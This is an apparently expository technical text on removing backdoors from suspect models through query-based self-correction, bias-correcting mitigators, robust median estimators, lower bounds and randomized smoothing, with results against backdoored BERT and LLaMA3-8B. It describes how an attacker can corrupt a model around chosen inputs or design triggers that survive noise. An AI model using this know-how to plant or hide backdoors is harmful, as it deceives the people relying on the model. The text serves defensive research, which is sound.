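Like the earlier self-correctors, this one works only if the model is a fixed function. If Eve hosts the model, she could even work out from the queries which filing the office is checking, because the two points of each pair lie on a line through x*, and two pairs are generally enough to locate it. Arora and colleagues (2024) study an adversary who can change up to t values of a function after each answer. Against this adversary, the classical linearity test, which queries two random points and their sum, needs on the order of t queries. If the tester makes fewer, the adversary can erase every point that would complete such a triple.

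### Whether errors have to grow with the number of variables

Errors grow because both points lie on the same side of x*. At the centre of a ball, we can avoid this by averaging f(w) and f(−w), where w is uniform over the ball and therefore −w is too. The average gives the value at the centre without magnifying errors. This works only at the centre of a symmetric domain, and an input at the boundary may have no points on its far side.

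Fleming and Yoshida use a different method for inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The difficulty is the same as on the ball, because p − x has a different distribution from x when x is Gaussian and p is a fixed non-zero point. But the difference is small if p is close to the origin. A shift of length 1/50 changes the distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation distance. They therefore divide p by a whole number k that brings it within 1/50 of the origin, compute the corrected value at that point, and multiply it by k. In 100 dimensions, a typical Gaussian input is about 10 from the origin, so k is about 500.

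If the function's good values are exact, multiplying by k introduces no error. In *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to answers that may be slightly off, using a median instead of a majority vote. In their version, multiplying by k also multiplies the errors by k. Each estimate adds two answers, so an error of size α can grow to 1,000α.

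The same idea works better on the unit ball. For n = 100, the buyer can estimate h(x*) − h(0) by querying f at a random u and at u + x*/40, then multiplying the difference by 40. The average of f(w) and f(−w) gives an estimate of h(0) to add back. Shifting the ball by 1/40 moves about 10% of its volume outside the domain, so most estimates are still good. Errors grow by a factor of at most 81, compared with 801 for the algorithm's largest multipliers. For larger n, the factor is roughly 8√n.

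For general convex domains, however, a buyer who only queries the model and wants the linear rule's value everywhere can't avoid an error that grows in proportion to n. Take a pyramid in 100 dimensions whose tip is x*. With so many dimensions, 99% of its volume lies in the lowest 4.5% of its height. Consider two linear rules that agree at the base and differ steadily more towards the tip. If they differ by at most 2δ₀ on the lowest 99% of the volume, they can differ by 44δ₀ at the tip. A model halfway between them is within δ₀ of both on 99% of inputs, so the buyer can't tell from its answers which rule is correct. Any value the buyer chooses for the tip is off by at least 22δ₀ under one of the two rules. In n dimensions, this lower bound is about n/4.6 times δ₀. It doesn't apply to a buyer who also has clean samples, because that buyer can use the labels to tell which rule is correct.

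## Removing the bias an attacker can still introduce

The basic linear method keeps its answer within a tolerance of the linear rule h, but Eve decides where in that range the answer falls. In the tax estimator with 100 variables, suppose the domain is the unit ball and the input x* is at its centre. About 99% of the ball's volume lies at distances between 0.955 and 1 from the centre. If the error of Eve's model rises linearly with distance, from 5 cents too low at 0.955 to 5 cents too high at 1, extending that line to distance zero gives an error of −$2.17. Almost every pair of points then gives an estimate that is $2.17 too low, so the median estimate is also $2.17 too low.

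Clean samples can expose such a bias because their correct labels show how far off the model is at those points. Goldwasser and colleagues use these samples in an improved mitigator that aims to remove the bias and make errors grow more slowly than the number of variables, n.

### Splitting an estimate into truth, bias and noise

The improved mitigator requires benign noise in the ground truth, which means that every correct label has the form y = h(x) + η, where the noise η is independent of x, symmetric about zero and subgaussian (large values are at least as rare as under a bell curve). Eve cannot influence this noise, but her model f can still be arbitrary on a small share of inputs.

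As in the basic method, x and x′ are two uniformly distributed points on a ray from x*, at distances r and r′, and λ = r/(r − r′). The basic method extrapolates from the model's answers at both points. The improved one uses the correct label at x and the model's answer at x′:

g = (1 − λ)·y + λ·f(x′).

Let y′ = h(x′) + η′ be the label that x′ would have, which the buyer never sees. The model's answer f(x′) equals h(x′) + η′ plus the model's error, f(x′) − y′. The two values of h extrapolate to h(x*), which leaves

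g = h(x*) + b′ + N,

where b′ = λ·(f(x′) − y′) is the bias and N = (1 − λ)·η + λ·η′ is noise. Eve's answers affect only b′.

The buyer can't compute b′ without the missing label y′, but can compute the same quantity with the two points exchanged:

b = (1 − λ)·(f(x) − y).

Swapping x and x′ turns λ into 1 − λ. Given the ray, the two distances are independent draws from the same density, so b has the same distribution as b′. In the example with the 5-cent errors and noiseless labels, b and b′ from the same pair always sum to −$2.17, so each averages about −$1.09. Subtracting b from g therefore removes the bias on average.

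### Why the correction comes from another pair

Some of the estimates may be wildly wrong, so the mitigator takes medians. For the median to be right, the errors have to be symmetric about zero, and an average of zero doesn't guarantee that. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the difference of two identically distributed variables may not be symmetric. Suppose (X, Y) is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). X and Y each take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, but X − Y is −1 in the first two cases and 2 in the third, so its average is zero and its median is −1.

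This can't happen if X and Y are independent, because swapping them then changes only the sign of the difference. The algorithm therefore takes g and b from different pairs:

1. Draw s clean samples (x, y), and for each one draw a second point x′ on the ray from x* through x.
2. Drop every pair for which |λ| or |1 − λ| exceeds 4n.
3. Match up the remaining pairs two by two. Compute g from one and b from the other, and subtract b from g.
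4. Combine the resulting differences with a mean-of-medians estimator.

The subtraction also balances the extreme values. If Eve's corrupted answers raise b′ by a million dollars in 5% of pairs, they raise b by the same amount equally often, and subtracting b then lowers the result by a million dollars.

### Taking medians first and the mean afterwards

The mean-of-medians estimator splits m values into about √m batches of about √m values each, takes the median of each batch, and averages the medians. Taking medians discards extreme values, and averaging them reduces the remaining random error.

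Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier*, proposed this estimator for algorithms that repeatedly choose between options with noisy rewards. They wanted to handle symmetric noise with such heavy tails that it has no mean. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the analysis to contamination of any size. Their theorem assumes that the values, including the contamination, are symmetric about μ, and that at least two thirds of them lie within B of μ. The estimate then has mean μ. For large enough m, it misses μ by t or more with probability at most

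4·exp(−γ√m), where γ is the smaller of 1/100 and 2t²/B².

For a fixed failure probability, the error therefore shrinks in proportion to B/m^(1/4).

For example, suppose 10,201 values are drawn from a distribution centred on zero, in which a third of values are −1, a third are +1, a sixth are minus one million and a sixth are plus one million. If the values are split into 101 batches of 101, the median of each batch is almost certain to be −1 or +1, with equal probability. The average of the 101 medians is typically about 0.1 away from zero. The ordinary median of all 10,201 values would be −1 or +1, and it would still be one or the other with more data.

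Statisticians more often use the reverse procedure, median-of-means, which averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. Here each batch contains about 34 huge values, which rarely cancel exactly, so about half the time the result is off by roughly 10,000 or more. Larger contamination would increase the error.

*On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves error bounds for median-of-means that require more than twice as many batches as corrupted values, so that most batches contain no corrupted values. If a third of the values are corrupted, each batch can hold only one value, which makes the estimator an ordinary median. With less contamination, the batches can be larger, and the estimator's error is then within a constant factor of the best possible for data with finite variance.

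Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the weakness of median-of-means with an example in which a third of the values are −1, a third are +1 and a third are some large number c. The contamination is all on one side, which violates the symmetry condition of their theorem. The median of a large batch is almost always +1, so the mean of medians approaches 1 instead of the correct value, 0. This is much better than an error on the scale of c, but the error shrinks to zero only if the contamination is symmetric. The mitigator's subtraction step provides this symmetry.

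### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem for the improved mitigator assumes that the model is within δ/n of the correct label on at least 90% of inputs. The prediction for any x* then has mean h(x*), and except with negligible probability it is within

(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ

of h(x*). With s = √n·ln(n) clean samples and a large enough n, this is at most δ/n^(1/10). The error has grown by a factor of n^(9/10), compared with a factor proportional to n for the basic method. The number of clean samples also grows more slowly than the roughly n samples needed to learn the rule from scratch.

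The clean samples don't depend on x*, so the tax office could reuse them for every filing instead of doing new audits, as long as Eve couldn't learn them. Reusing them would make the errors on different filings correlated, however.

In exchange, the condition on the ground truth is stricter. The basic method allows the correct labels to depart from the linear rule by any amount on 1% of inputs, but the improved method requires the rule to hold on every input, apart from the noise. The noise must also be small. If the model's tolerance δ/n is 5 cents and its error rate may be as high as 10%, the subgaussian scale σ of the noise can be at most about 2 cents. Finally, the noise must be symmetric, which it isn't if auditors sometimes miss income but never invent any.

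When the labels are noisy, the proof that predictions are unbiased has a small gap. It infers that the sum of N and b′ − b is symmetric because each term is, but this doesn't follow, since N and b′ depend on the same λ. For example, suppose the true rule is zero everywhere, the labels are +σ or −σ at random, and Eve's model always returns σ. A quarter of the combined estimates then equal σ exactly, and the rest are spread almost evenly above and below it, so the medians of large batches settle at σ instead of zero.

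This leftover bias does little harm. If the noise never exceeds σ, neither does the bias, because |λ| and |1 − λ| differ by at most 1. The theorem already requires σ to be smaller than the model's tolerance. With noiseless labels, the symmetry is exact and the bias is zero.

Eve can also still control the variance of a prediction, within the tolerance. The client in the earlier example has a true gap of $1,050, just above the $1,000 that triggers an audit. If the estimate is unbiased and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, an audit is almost certain. But if Eve can increase the standard deviation to $100, the client avoids the audit about 31% of the time.

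### How large is large enough?

The theorem is asymptotic to an extreme degree. Its bound on the failure probability is

4·exp(−(ln s)²/1152).

This bound is negligible in the formal sense, but at s = one billion it is still about 2.8, and a bound above 1 does not constrain a probability. It drops below 1 only at about s = 2 × 10¹⁷, which corresponds to about 10³¹ variables under the theorem's choice of s = √n·ln(n). The simplified error bound of δ/n^(1/10) holds only for n above 10⁵¹.

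The printed proof also loses a factor of 4 in Hoeffding's inequality because it uses B as the range of the batch medians. The medians can lie anywhere between μ − B and μ + B, so the range is 2B. Zhong and colleagues have the correct constant in their version. With the correct constant, the failure bound stays above 1 until s exceeds 10³⁴.

The theorem therefore shows that a mitigator can, in principle, use fewer clean samples than learning requires and still make errors grow more slowly than n, but it gives no usable guarantee for a model of realistic size. This is partly a weakness of the proof. With noiseless labels, each combined estimate is h(x*) plus the difference of two independent draws from the same distribution. Most draws lie in a limited range, so two of them are often close, and there can't be a gap in the estimates around h(x*) like the one between −1 and +1 in the earlier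 example. The actual error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√s, much faster than the theorem's rate.

The rest of the bias depends on the choice of estimator. The batches only need to be large enough that their medians are not extreme values. Zhong and colleagues prove that smaller batches bring the error rate close to 1/√m, where m is the number of values. *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions* (Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel, 2023) gives a method that achieves a rate of 1/√m for symmetric data. The method also works in many dimensions and when an attacker corrupts a small share of the values asymmetrically. It builds on the Huber loss, which penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size.

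Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this method converges faster, but they prefer the mean of medians because a security mechanism benefits from being simple. An even simpler option comes from Novikov and colleagues, who remark that for uncorrupted symmetric data it is enough to add a little symmetric noise to each value and take a single median. The combined estimates meet this condition when the labels are noiseless, since even their wild values are symmetric. The added noise fills any gap at the centre of their distribution.

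The mitigator could draw this noise uniformly from a range about twice as wide as the one that contains most of the estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, combining about 100,000 estimates would then keep the error below δ with 99.9% confidence. For large n, that takes roughly 250,000 clean samples. An office with fewer variables than that could fit the linear rule by ordinary regression and ignore Eve's model. With 250,000 variables, a final tolerance of $100 would still require the model to be within 0.04 cents of the correct label on most filings, although this is twenty times looser than the basic method's requirement.

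## Correcting a nearly polynomial model

A linear rule can't represent interactions between inputs. If a tax credit shrinks as income rises, for example, the tax owed depends on the product of two entries in the filing. Polynomials can include such products. The total degree d of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so a linear rule has degree 1 and a rule with products of two entries has degree 2. Goldwasser and colleagues extend their basic linear mitigator to polynomials of any degree, again using only queries to the suspect model. The number of queries stays small, but the model has to be far more accurate than in the linear case.

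The set-up is the same as in the linear method, except that h is now a polynomial of degree at most d. The suspect model f and h must each come within δ₀ of the correct label on all but a fraction ε of inputs, and the buyer wants h(x*) to within δ₁. The limit on ε is 1/(20d), or 2.5% for degree 2.

### More points on each ray

Along a ray from x*, h is now a polynomial in the distance r:

α₀ + α₁r + α₂r² + ... + α_d r^d.

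The buyer again wants the constant term, α₀. There are d + 1 unknown coefficients, so the buyer needs values at d + 1 points:

1. Draw a point uniformly from X, and follow the ray from x* through it to the boundary.
2. Draw d more points on the same ray, using the density from the linear method that makes each point uniform over X.
3. Divide the distances by the length of the ray, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and query f at all d + 1 points.
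4. Solve the resulting d + 1 linear equations and keep α₀.
5. Repeat this s times and output the median of the s values.

In step 4, the equation for a point at distance r has the multipliers 1, r, r², ..., r^d. These rows form a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible whenever the distances all differ.

Suppose X is the unit ball in 100 dimensions, x* is its centre and d is 2. Three typical distances are 0.984, 0.993 and 0.998. Solving the equations gives, to the nearest whole number,

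α₀ = 7,865·f(x₀) − 21,823·f(x₁) + 13,959·f(x₂).

The multipliers add up to 1, so if all three answers are one cent too high, the estimate is also one cent too high. But if the outer two are one cent too high and the middle one is one cent too low, the estimate is $436 too high. In a similar example, the linear method magnified errors about a hundredfold. At degree 2, the buyer has to work out the curvature of h from three points nearly the same distance from x*, and then extrapolate it a long way.

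### Bounding the growth of errors

The proof has to show that the points on a ray are usually not too close together. Divide the range of distances from 0 to 1 into 20d² intervals that are equally likely to contain a given point. Two given points fall in the same interval or in neighbouring ones with probability at most 3/(20d²). There are d(d + 1)/2 pairs of points, so the expected number of such close pairs is at most 3(d + 1)/(40d), which never exceeds 1/6. The probability of having any close pair is therefore also at most 1/6. (This is the reasoning of the birthday problem, with intervals in place of birthdays.)

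If there is no close pair, at least one whole interval separates any two points. The shortest interval is next to the boundary, where points are most concentrated, and its length is at least 1/(40nd²).

Walter Gautschi proved in 1962 that inverting a Vandermonde matrix can enlarge the largest error in the answers by at most the largest of these products, one for each point j:

∏ (1 + rᵢ) / |rᵢ − rⱼ|, taken over all points i other than j.

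Each numerator is at most 2 and each denominator is at least 1/(40nd²), so each of the d factors is at most 80nd². The errors therefore grow by a factor of at most (80nd²)^d.

Some of the answers may be arbitrary. At a uniformly random point, f differs from h by more than 2δ₀ with probability at most 2ε, so all d + 1 answers are within 2δ₀ of h with probability at least 4/5. There is a close pair with probability at most 1/6, so a single estimate is good with probability at least 1 − 1/5 − 1/6 = 19/30. A good estimate has error at most 2δ₀(80nd²)^d.

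The theorem sets

δ₀ = δ₁ / (4(80nd²)^d),

which makes that error at most δ₁/2. The theorem as printed multiplies by the power instead of dividing by it, which would allow the model to be less accurate than the result. The algorithm's list of assumptions and the proof both use the quotient.

The median is within δ₁/2 of h(x*) unless at least half of the estimates are bad. By Hoeffding's inequality, 260 repetitions make the probability of this less than 1 in 10,000. The canonical function is h, and on a random input the output differs from the correct label by δ₁ or more with probability at most ε plus this failure probability.

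Eve can still steer the label within the tolerance. The bias correction for linear models doesn't carry over directly, because it replaced one of the two model answers on a ray with a correct label. That left only one error, and the buyer could measure an independent copy of it from another clean sample. With three or more points on a ray, at least two model errors remain. To measure a copy of their combined effect, the buyer would need two clean samples on the same ray through x*, which random sampling almost never provides.

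### Four billion times more precise than the answer

For n = 100 and d = 2, the base 80nd² is 32,000. Its square is about a billion, and there is an extra factor of 4, so the model must be about 4 billion times more precise than the answer the buyer wants. The table gives the requirement for other degrees and the number of queries needed for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Degree | δ₁/δ₀ for n = 100 | Queries per label | Coefficients of a general polynomial |
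|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 520 | 101 |
| 2 | 4.1 billion | 780 | 5,151 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,040 | 176,851 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1,300 | 4,598,126 |

Learning a polynomial from scratch takes n^Ω(d) clean samples, roughly one for each coefficient. The mitigator needs clean samples only to check the model's accuracy, and the number of queries it makes, s(d + 1), doesn't depend on n. At degree 4, a buyer could label one filing with 1,300 queries instead of collecting more than four million audits.

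But hardly any model would qualify. If the tax office wants estimates within $100 of a degree-2 rule in 100 variables, the model has to be within 2.4 millionths of a cent of the correct label on 97.5% of filings. Many models return 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.05 cents apart near $4,200, or 20,000 times this limit. For a degree-3 rule, even 64-bit numbers are too far apart.

The correct labels must be equally close to the polynomial. The tax office fails this condition whatever Eve supplies, because rounding a correct label to the nearest cent can change it by half a cent, about 200,000 times the limit. The theorem therefore suits quantities computed to many digits from an exact formula, but not measurements or human judgements that a polynomial only approximates.

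### How much of the growth is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that growth of order n^Ω(d) is unavoidable for a buyer who can only query the model and wants the true value h(x*). Take the unit ball, let d be even, and consider two possible ground truths:

- h₀(x) = 0 everywhere
- h₁(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre.

At the centre, h₀ is 0 and h₁ is 1. Elsewhere they are nearly equal, because most of the ball's volume is close to its surface, where |x|² is close to 1. The two functions differ by n^(−d/4) or more only if |x|² is at most 1 − 1/√n, and the share of the ball where this happens is

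(1 − 1/√n)^(n/2) ≤ e^(−√n/2).

Now suppose the suspect model returns 0 for every input. It is accurate to within n^(−d/4) almost everywhere, whichever of the two functions is the true one. The buyer sees only zeros either way, so the estimate at the centre has the same distribution for both functions and must often be off by at least ½ for one of them. An error of n^(−d/4) in the model can therefore lead to an error of at least ½ in the estimate.

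For n = 100 and d = 2, the two functions differ by less than 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball, so this argument shows only that errors must grow at least fivefold, which is far below the factor of 4 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that a more elaborate version also covers buyers who have clean samples. This makes sense for large n, since with 10,000 variables only about one sample in 10²² would land where the functions differ noticeably. But with 100 variables, about one sample in 200 does, so a few hundred clean labels could be enough to tell the functions apart.

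A cone gives a much stronger bound, by the same argument as the pyramid in the linear case. In 100 dimensions, 97.5% of its volume lies in the lowest 3.6% of its height. The Chebyshev polynomial T₂(t) = 2t² − 1 stays between −1 and 1 while t is between −1 and 1, and outside that interval it grows as fast as any degree-2 polynomial with this property can. If we stretch the interval to cover the lowest 3.6% of the height, the tip is at t = 54.2, where T₂ is about 5,900. Let the ground truth be either δ₀T₂ or −δ₀T₂, and let the model again return 0. The model is within δ₀ of both on 97.5% of inputs, and any answer at the tip is off by at least 5,900δ₀ under one of them. For general n and d, the same construction gives a factor of about

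½(4n / ln(1/ε))^d,

so the growth really is of order n^d for a fixed degree.

Cones are also the worst case. *Norming Sets and Related Remez-type Inequalities* (2013) describes a sharp theorem by Yuri Brudnyi and Michael Ganzburg, which implies that a polynomial that is small on most of a convex body can be no larger elsewhere than the matching Chebyshev polynomial is at the tip of a cone. If a buyer with unlimited time found a degree-2 polynomial that fits the model's answers as well as h does, it would be within 4δ₀ of h on at least 90% of the domain and, by the theorem, within about 60,000δ₀ of h everywhere.

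The best possible factor for this example is therefore between 5,900 and 60,000, and most of the 4 billion comes from loose constants in the proof. The algorithm also does better than its guarantee. About half of all random triples on a ray in 100 dimensions magnify errors by less than 100,000, compared with the billion that the proof allows for. Querying more than three points on each ray and fitting a curve that ignores outliers might bring the buyer closer to the best possible factor. But even with a factor of 5,900, an estimate to within $100 would require a model accurate to about 1.7 cents.

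### Ways to avoid the growth

The factor depends on n because the promise about the model concerns a share of the volume. *A dimension-free discrete Remez-type inequality on the polytorus* (2023) points out that any bound of this kind based on volume alone must depend on the dimension. Dimension-free bounds do exist for some specially structured sets, including discrete ones. If the model were accurate at every point of such a set, its values there would determine the polynomial elsewhere with an error that does not grow with n. But a discrete set has no volume, so Eve could corrupt the model at every point of it without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

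Another way is to collect enough clean samples to cover the whole domain. In *Outlier Robust Multivariate Polynomial Regression*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) study learning from random samples in which some labels are arbitrary and the rest are off by at most σ. Their algorithm divides a cube into small cells and takes the median label in each one. The polynomial it finds differs from the true one by at most a constant multiple of σ at every point of the cube, whatever the number of variables. However, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with n. They prove that this growth is unavoidable for polynomials of degree up to d in each variable, so the method is practical only for a few variables.

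The buyer could also accept a weaker guarantee. The lower bounds apply to recovering the true value, but the definition of a removed backdoor requires only a canonical label. A mitigator could, for instance, return 0 for every input near the centre of the ball. This would barely affect average accuracy, and Eve would have no influence on those labels, but they would be useless to anyone whose input was there. The polynomial mitigator meets the stricter standard of approximately recovering h(x*), which partly explains its large factor.

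The problem disappears when answers are either exactly right or wrong. The earlier corrector for polynomials over a finite field also multiplies answers by constants and adds the results, but arithmetic modulo a prime has no small errors for multiplication to enlarge. If all the answers are correct, the result is exactly correct. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) states a stronger version of that corrector, which works even if the program is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. This tolerance doesn't shrink as the degree rises, as long as the field is much larger than the square of the degree. Over the reals, the mitigator's tolerance is 1/(20d) for degree d, which is only 0.5% at degree 10.

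Exactness also helps when the labels are real numbers but the inputs are bits. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) gives a corrector for real-valued linear functions of n bits that recovers the exact value at any input. The corrector needs on the order of log n / log log n queries, and the share of wrong answers must be below about log log n / log n. Both conditions slowly get harder to meet as n grows, whereas the mitigator for convex domains uses a number of queries that doesn't depend on n. But the corrector doesn't have to extrapolate from inexact values.

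### When the input distribution is unknown

The mitigator requires inputs that are uniform over a known convex domain, but the closest earlier method does not. Arora and colleagues (2022), whose method for linear functions appeared above, designed a test of whether a function is close to some polynomial of degree d when the inputs come from an unknown distribution. The test includes a two-stage self-corrector.

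Near the origin, the corrector finds the value at a point p by drawing a Gaussian vector q and querying f at p + q, p + 2q and so on, up to p + (d + 1)q. At degree 2 it computes

3f(p + q) − 3f(p + 2q) + f(p + 3q),

with the same multipliers as in the earlier finite-field example. They are small because the queries are evenly spaced and far apart. This works only within a distance of 1/(3d)⁶ from the origin, where adding p hardly changes the distribution of the queries. For any other input, the corrector computes the value at d + 1 points inside this tiny ball and extrapolates outwards. At degree 2 the ball's radius is 1/46,656, so for a typical Gaussian input in 100 dimensions the extrapolation covers nearly half a million times the radius.

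Goldwasser and colleagues raise two objections to using this method against backdoors. It assumes that the function is within a small distance α of a polynomial at every input, which rules out backdoors from the start, and a buyer can't verify that assumption by sampling. Both objections apply to the theorem for inexact answers, but the method may be more robust than the theorem. Arora and colleagues remark that their test should also work for functions that are wrong on a small share of inputs, because the queries would probably miss those inputs.

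A more serious difficulty for a buyer is that the corrector needs good answers from the model at Gaussian points of several widths, whatever the population distribution is. The tax office can check Eve's model only on real filings, so Eve could corrupt the model's answers at the Gaussian points without lowering its measured accuracy.

The second objection concerns the size of the errors. The test accepts functions within α of a polynomial everywhere, but is guaranteed to reject only those more than β away from every polynomial on a noticeable share of inputs. The ratio β/α grows as 2^(n^O(d)), compared with n^O(d) for the mitigator. At degree 2 with 100 variables, the mitigator needs answers with about 32 more bits of precision than its result, whereas the number of extra bits the test needs grows as a power of n.

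This comparison is somewhat unfair to the test, which has to establish that a suitable polynomial h exists, while the mitigator's theorem assumes it. Most of the test's error growth comes from proving that a function that looks like a low-degree polynomial along every line is close to a single polynomial on the whole space.

In *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, Arora and colleagues later reduced the number of queries in this test from the order of d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε) to d⁵ + d²/ε, where ε is the share of disagreement that the test must detect. They noticed that the corrected values need to be right only about half the time, because one correct value that disagrees with f is enough to reject f. This reduction doesn't help a buyer who wants a trustworthy label for a particular input, because the buyer still has to repeat the correction until the answer is almost certainly right.

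## Why averaging over nearby inputs gives a weaker guarantee

The linear and polynomial mitigators label an input by querying the suspect model at points spread over the whole domain. This works only if the correct labels follow a formula that links those points. Randomized smoothing, a more common defence, queries the model only at points close to the input. It requires only that correct labels rarely change over short distances, but an attacker who knows which input matters can corrupt the model's outputs at all the points around it.

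### A vote among noisy copies

Suppose the suspect model M takes n real numbers and outputs +1 or −1. To label an input x, the buyer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n numbers and queries M on the noisy input. The buyer repeats this many times and returns the most frequent output. If σ is zero, this is the same as using M directly. If σ is huge, x has almost no effect on the noisy input, and every input gets the same label.

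Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for this method in 2019, which Alam and Saalmann state in their lecture notes. Let p be the probability that M gives the winning answer on a noisy copy of x. The smoothed model then gives the same answer at every point within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

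The formula comes from a worst case. Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The winning answer loses the most probability if M changes its answer along a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and reaches one half when r = R.

The buyer has to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius they can guarantee. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the buyer can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Doubling that radius at the same σ would take about 16 million copies that all get the same answer. A larger σ also increases the radius for a given p, but it adds more noise to the input, which tends to bring p closer to one half.

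This guarantee can defeat Eve's tax evasion service, at least for changes to numerical entries. If the smoothed model flags a filing as fraud and R is larger than the change Eve sells, it also flags the changed filing. The theorem holds for every function M, backdoored or not. But it guarantees only that the smoothed model gives the same answer throughout the ball around x, and that answer may be wrong.

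### The averaging defence of 2022

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a similar defence for models that return a number between −1 and 1. The buyer averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, which defines a smoothed model h̃. They chose numerical outputs because an average can change gradually everywhere, while a classifier that uses both labels always has some inputs next to a boundary, where a tiny change flips the answer.

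If h is the suspect model, the theorem gives two bounds:

- For any inputs x and y, h̃(x) and h̃(y) differ by at most (e√2/σ) times the distance between x and y.
- The average error of h̃ exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√n.

The first bound requires no assumption about the ground truth. The second assumes that inputs are uniform over some region and that the ground truth is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. ARC, the research group behind the rival definition of backdoor defence, describes the method as needing a smooth model, but the theorem places this condition on the ground truth, which matters because Eve controls the model.

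Both proofs have small gaps. The proof of the first bound omits a cross term, but the bound is still true. Comparing the two distributions of noisy copies directly improves its constant from about 3.8/σ to 0.8/σ. The proof of the second bound sets all labels outside the region to zero, so it works only if the ground truth also approaches zero at the region's edge.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the defence can estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% confidence using only about 1,060 queries, whatever the number of variables. The buyer can measure the accuracy of h̃ on clean samples instead of relying on the second bound.

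According to the 2022 paper, this defence works only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor uses and chooses a σ well above it. An attacker who knows σ can design the backdoor to use larger changes. For example, the backdoor based on digital signatures can use error-correcting codes to keep working despite the noise. The buyer would then have to notice these larger changes by other means. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the model useless even on ordinary inputs.

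### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Eve's list of favoured people is harder to defend against, because her clients don't change their filings. She can make the model wrong at a client's filing x* and everywhere around it, but smoothing relies on the model being right at most points near x*. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can violate this condition at any chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy. They conclude that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors, though it can be against ordinary adversarial examples.

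Suppose inputs are uniform over the unit ball in 100 dimensions. A ball of radius 0.4 around x* contains at most 0.4¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 10⁻⁴⁰. With σ = 0.03, a noisy copy is typically about 0.3 from x*, because the noise has length about σ√n. Only about three copies in a million are more than 0.4 away, so if Eve corrupts this ball, she controls practically every vote. After 1,000 unanimous votes, the buyer would correctly certify that her wrong answer is stable within a radius of 0.07.

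Adding more noise helps little. With σ = 0.07, the noisy copies are typically about 0.7 from x*, and Eve can corrupt a ball of radius 0.9 around x*. That ball contains all but about one in 20,000 of the copies, but less than one part in 37,000 of the domain.

The basic linear mitigator avoids this attack because each of its queries is uniform over the domain. Even with 6,400 queries, the probability that any of them lands in the ball of radius 0.4 is at most about 10⁻³⁶.

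Noisy copies can also fall outside the domain. A typical point of the 100-dimensional ball is so close to the surface that, with σ = 0.04, about 96% of its noisy copies land outside. The model's accuracy on real inputs does not depend on its answers there, so Eve can choose them freely. Photographs have the same problem, because a photograph with added noise is not a typical photograph. Testing the smoothed model on clean samples would expose widespread corruption of this kind, but not corruption around a single input.

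This attack can affect a tiny share of inputs because the inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the 2022 defence uses σ = 0.1 and the ground truth changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If h̃ is off by 1 at x*, its error can shrink by at most 9 per unit of distance, so the error is at least ½ everywhere within 0.056 of x*. If the inputs are single numbers between −1 and 1 and x* isn't near an end, this neighbourhood covers about 5.6% of the domain, enough for a buyer to notice. In the 100-dimensional ball, it contains less than 10⁻¹²⁵ of the volume. Smoothness and average accuracy together can therefore protect every input in one dimension, but not in 100.

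### Results on real networks

Smoothing has a large practical advantage, because its assumption is plausible for many tasks. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but nobody knows an equation that gives its label from the labels of random photographs. Researchers have also tested smoothing on networks that people use. Alam and Saalmann describe self-correction as less general than smoothing, but with stronger worst-case guarantees.

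He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, studied a situation close to that of Eve's customer, in which a user downloads a backdoored language model and trains it further on their own data. The defence makes 20 copies of the model and adds noise to the weights of the ten layers nearest the output in each. It also randomly edits the input text, concentrating on passages where edits change the model's output most, and then takes a vote.

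In tests of the new method on a standard set of film-review sentences, an attack called RIPPLe still succeeded 45.1% of the time on BERT-base, a small older model, and 26.8% of the time on the larger LLaMA3-8B. With TextGuard, an earlier certified defence, it succeeded 52.6% and 30.0% of the time. The new method also needs access to the weights, and its proof assumes that the smoothed model already agrees with a clean model on inputs without a trigger, an assumption that Eve's list violates.

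*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses only queries to defend object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image. It distorts the image in many ways, including noise, blur and artificial snow, repairs each version with an image-generating model, and keeps the detections that are consistent across the versions. Against one attack on the COCO image collection, the defence raised the detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 0.4% to 52.0% and cut the attack's success rate to 1.5%.

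The variety of distortions matters, since a different attack still succeeded 30.0% of the time after a single type of blur followed by repair. The method relies on triggers failing under at least some distortions, which Zeng and colleagues observed for triggers planted by data poisoning. They don't prove that this holds for every trigger, and a supplier who knew about the defence could try to train one that survives all the distortions.

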